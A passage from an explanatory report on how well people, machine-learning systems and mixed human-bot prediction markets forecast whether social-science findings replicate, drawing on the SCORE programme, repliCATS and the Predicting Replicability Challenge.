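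The medians are therefore the fairer figures, but with 37 claims they are uncertain too. True accuracy could plausibly be from 57% to 85% for Replication Markets and from 51% to 80% for repliCATS, so the data do not show which method is better. Neither median reached the 80% that Twardy had hoped for, and the market did no better than earlier markets.

Another SCORE analysis, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* by Abatayo and colleagues, found weaker forecasts. The correlations between replication outcomes and the programme's human and machine forecasts ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23. If half of the claims replicate, an area under the curve of 0.76 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, which is near the top of that range. The median is about the same as the 0.24 for surprise ratings in the 2015 project, though it includes machine forecasts,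 which did worse than human ones.

### Plausibility ratings in repliCATS

The repliCATS team also collected the kind of judgement that the common-sense rule depends on. In the pilot, participants said whether they found the effect behind each claim plausible, yes or no. In later workshops, which assessed 200 whole papers, they rated from 0 to 100 how well the main claim fitted what they already believed.

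The instructions for those workshops, repliCATS's *Resources for participants* (2021), separate this rating from the forecast. Participants were to state their belief about the effect regardless of the study's design, and only then look critically for reasons this particular study might or might not replicate. Someone could therefore rate ego depletion as highly plausible and still expect a laboratory test of it to fail.

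No published analysis appears to show whether the plausibility ratings predicted replication, or how much they overlapped with the replicability estimates. Wintle and colleagues tested whether expertise, understanding of the claim, narrow estimates and breadth of reasoning were associated with accuracy, but plausibility is not among their listed research questions. Abatayo and colleagues found that other possible indicators of credibility correlated only weakly with repeatability (median 0.08), but their summary gives no separate figure for plausibility.

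The data are public, so anyone could now test whether plausibility ratings predict replication. The pilot ratings are in aggreCAT, a software package for combining forecasts, and the team offers the larger dataset for studies of plausibility, among other things. The pilot's 25 claims are too few to settle the question. If plausibility predicted replication as well as the 2015 surprise ratings did, an analysis of 25 claims would find a significant correlation only about one time in five. The programme's first phase produced replications of 139 papers. If participants also rated the plausibility of all of those claims, the chance of finding a significant correlation would be about 80%.

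The correlation between the plausibility and replicability ratings matters as much as their correlations with outcomes. The guide lists a claim's plausibility among the things to consider and tells participants that their view of it will probably influence their forecast. Suppose plausibility correlates with replication at 0.24 and the replicability estimate does so at 0.45. If the two ratings correlate with each other at about 0.53 or more, plausibility adds nothing useful for a forecaster who already has the replicability estimate. It could still be valuable to a reader who has nothing else, since rating it takes seconds and the full procedure takes half an hour.

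### Beginners and experienced forecasters on COVID-19 research

SCORE researchers also used the repliCATS procedure to test whether forecasters need training in research. They chose 100 claims about the COVID-19 pandemic from preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The forecasters were 88 beginners and 98 more experienced people, who were older, had published more and did better on a quiz about statistics and research methods. The two groups differed in their skill at judging studies, since neither had expert knowledge of all the subjects. Everyone worked in teams of four to six and judged at least ten claims.

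*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compares their second-round estimates with 29 high-powered replications, of which 19 (66%) succeeded:

| | Beginners | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 69% | 65% |
| Claims predicted correctly | 69% | 61% |
| Correlation with outcomes | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Both groups estimated the overall replication rate almost exactly, whereas forecasters in earlier projects had usually overestimated it. But both were poor at telling which claims would replicate. Predicting success every time would have been right for 66% of claims, between the beginners' 69% and the experienced group's 61%, and neither group's forecasts correlated significantly with the outcomes. The beginners changed their estimates more after the discussion. The gap in accuracy between the groups is only about two claims, so it does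 not show that experience makes people worse at forecasting.

The pandemic may have been an unusually hard subject for forecasters. In the spring of 2020 nobody had long experience of lockdowns or how people respond to them, so forecasters had little evidence of their own to draw on, whatever their training.

### Three machine systems

DARPA was mainly interested in automated scores, because people could not keep up with the number of published papers. In promising earlier work, *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) used machine learning on data from past replication projects, with as little human judgement as possible. Their model predicted 71% of outcomes correctly.

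Three SCORE teams built more elaborate systems. Sarah Rajtmajer's team at Pennsylvania State University created a prediction market whose traders were all bots. A team at the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Together, the teams tried models based on a paper's features, automated reasoning over networks of linked facts, and programs that analyse the structure of a paper's argument.

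In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues report that the three systems' scores modestly matched the spread of human judgements but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science concluded that the earlier evidence for machine forecasts should be treated with some caution.

One likely reason is that the teams designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements, since SCORE had thousands of these and few replications. A machine that copies human forecasts imperfectly repeats their errors and adds its own. If its scores correlate at 0.5 with the human forecasts, the human forecasts correlate at 0.45 with the outcomes, and the scores contain no other useful information, then the scores will correlate with the outcomes at only about 0.22.

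### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public contest to predict whether research claims would replicate. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. The organisers gave them hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, teams received the article's details, the wording of the result and, where available, its effect size and p value. They then estimated the probability that the claim would replicate, and the organisers compared their Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

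| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (November 2025) | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 (early 2026) | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 (August 2026) | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that in the opening round every team did better than random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average, but worse than a constant forecast of 50%. This was true even though each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts and the organisers counted only the best one.

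Before round 2 the teams received the outcomes from round 1, so they could train on SCORE claims, which come from many fields. The older replication projects mostly covered psychology and economics experiments. Seven of the 15 teams were also new. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that every team's best entry beat 0.25. Of the claims that the teams rated highest, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. A preprint on both rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median area under the curve rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Both are still below the human medians, though the humans judged different claims.

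Round 3 used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Round 3 Results* reports that about 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones, so the models still sorted claims fairly well. Their main weakness was overconfidence, as the claims they rated most likely to replicate replicated far less often than they predicted.

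Even a gap of 32 points leaves little room for such errors. A Brier score is the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus a reward for sorting the claims, plus a penalty for probabilities that do not match the actual rates. In round 3 the uncertainty was 0.249. If 61% of the top fifth, 29% of the bottom fifth and about 47% of the rest replicated, the reward for sorting was about 0.010. A forecaster who gave exactly those three probabilities would have scored 0.239, so slight overconfidence was enough to push a team above 0.25. The same calculation gives a score of about 0.227 for round 2. The organisers think automated forecasts must consistently score below 0.20 to be a workable way of assessing research.

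Round 3 covered only 41 claims, so each team's top-rated fifth was about eight claims, and the difference from round 2 could partly be due to luck. The comparison with 0.25 also doesn't show whether the models beat a simple rule based on the p value, like the one that scored 0.196 on the 2015 findings.

### A market of people and bots

Rajtmajer's team also tried combining human and machine forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets the team ran in April 2023 with 97 researchers and trading bots. The markets covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose replication results were not yet public.

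The bots learned from 402 earlier replications. The researchers described each paper by 41 features, such as its statistics, its authors and the journal. Each bot represented one past paper, and when a new paper was similar enough, it bet that the new paper would have the same outcome. During training, bots that made a profit survived and produced slightly altered copies of themselves. In the live markets, each purchase of a contract raised its price a little, and the closing price after 12 hours was the forecast.

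The bots on their own predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76. Seventeen did, so the bots were right 57% of the time. The mixed markets were right about 16. For the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, the researchers also ran markets with people only. These were right about nine or ten, because the published price and prediction for one claim contradict each other. On the same 15 claims, the bots were right about eight and the mixed markets about seven.

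Chakravorti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the others. They compared average absolute errors, the average distance between forecast and outcome, which across the six fields were about 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.47 for the bots. But this measure rewards extreme forecasts. Someone who declared every claim certain to replicate would have had an average error of 0.43, lower than either. A review of the paper on PREreview, written with the help of language models, also objects that five claims per field are too few to rank the methods.

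The bots may have outweighed good human judgement. Each bot had $500 to trade with, while each person had $25 per market. One psychology claim closed at 0.17 when only people traded, 0.71 when only bots did, and 0.57 in the mixed market. The claim failed to replicate, so the people had been right, and the bots pulled the price to the wrong side of 0.50. People could also move the price the wrong way, as when a marketing claim that the bots priced at 0.76 fell to 0.35 once people joined in, but then replicated.

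In a survey afterwards, most participants said they had relied on their own beliefs about whether a claim would replicate. Others said they had followed price movements, some of which came from the many bots in the market.
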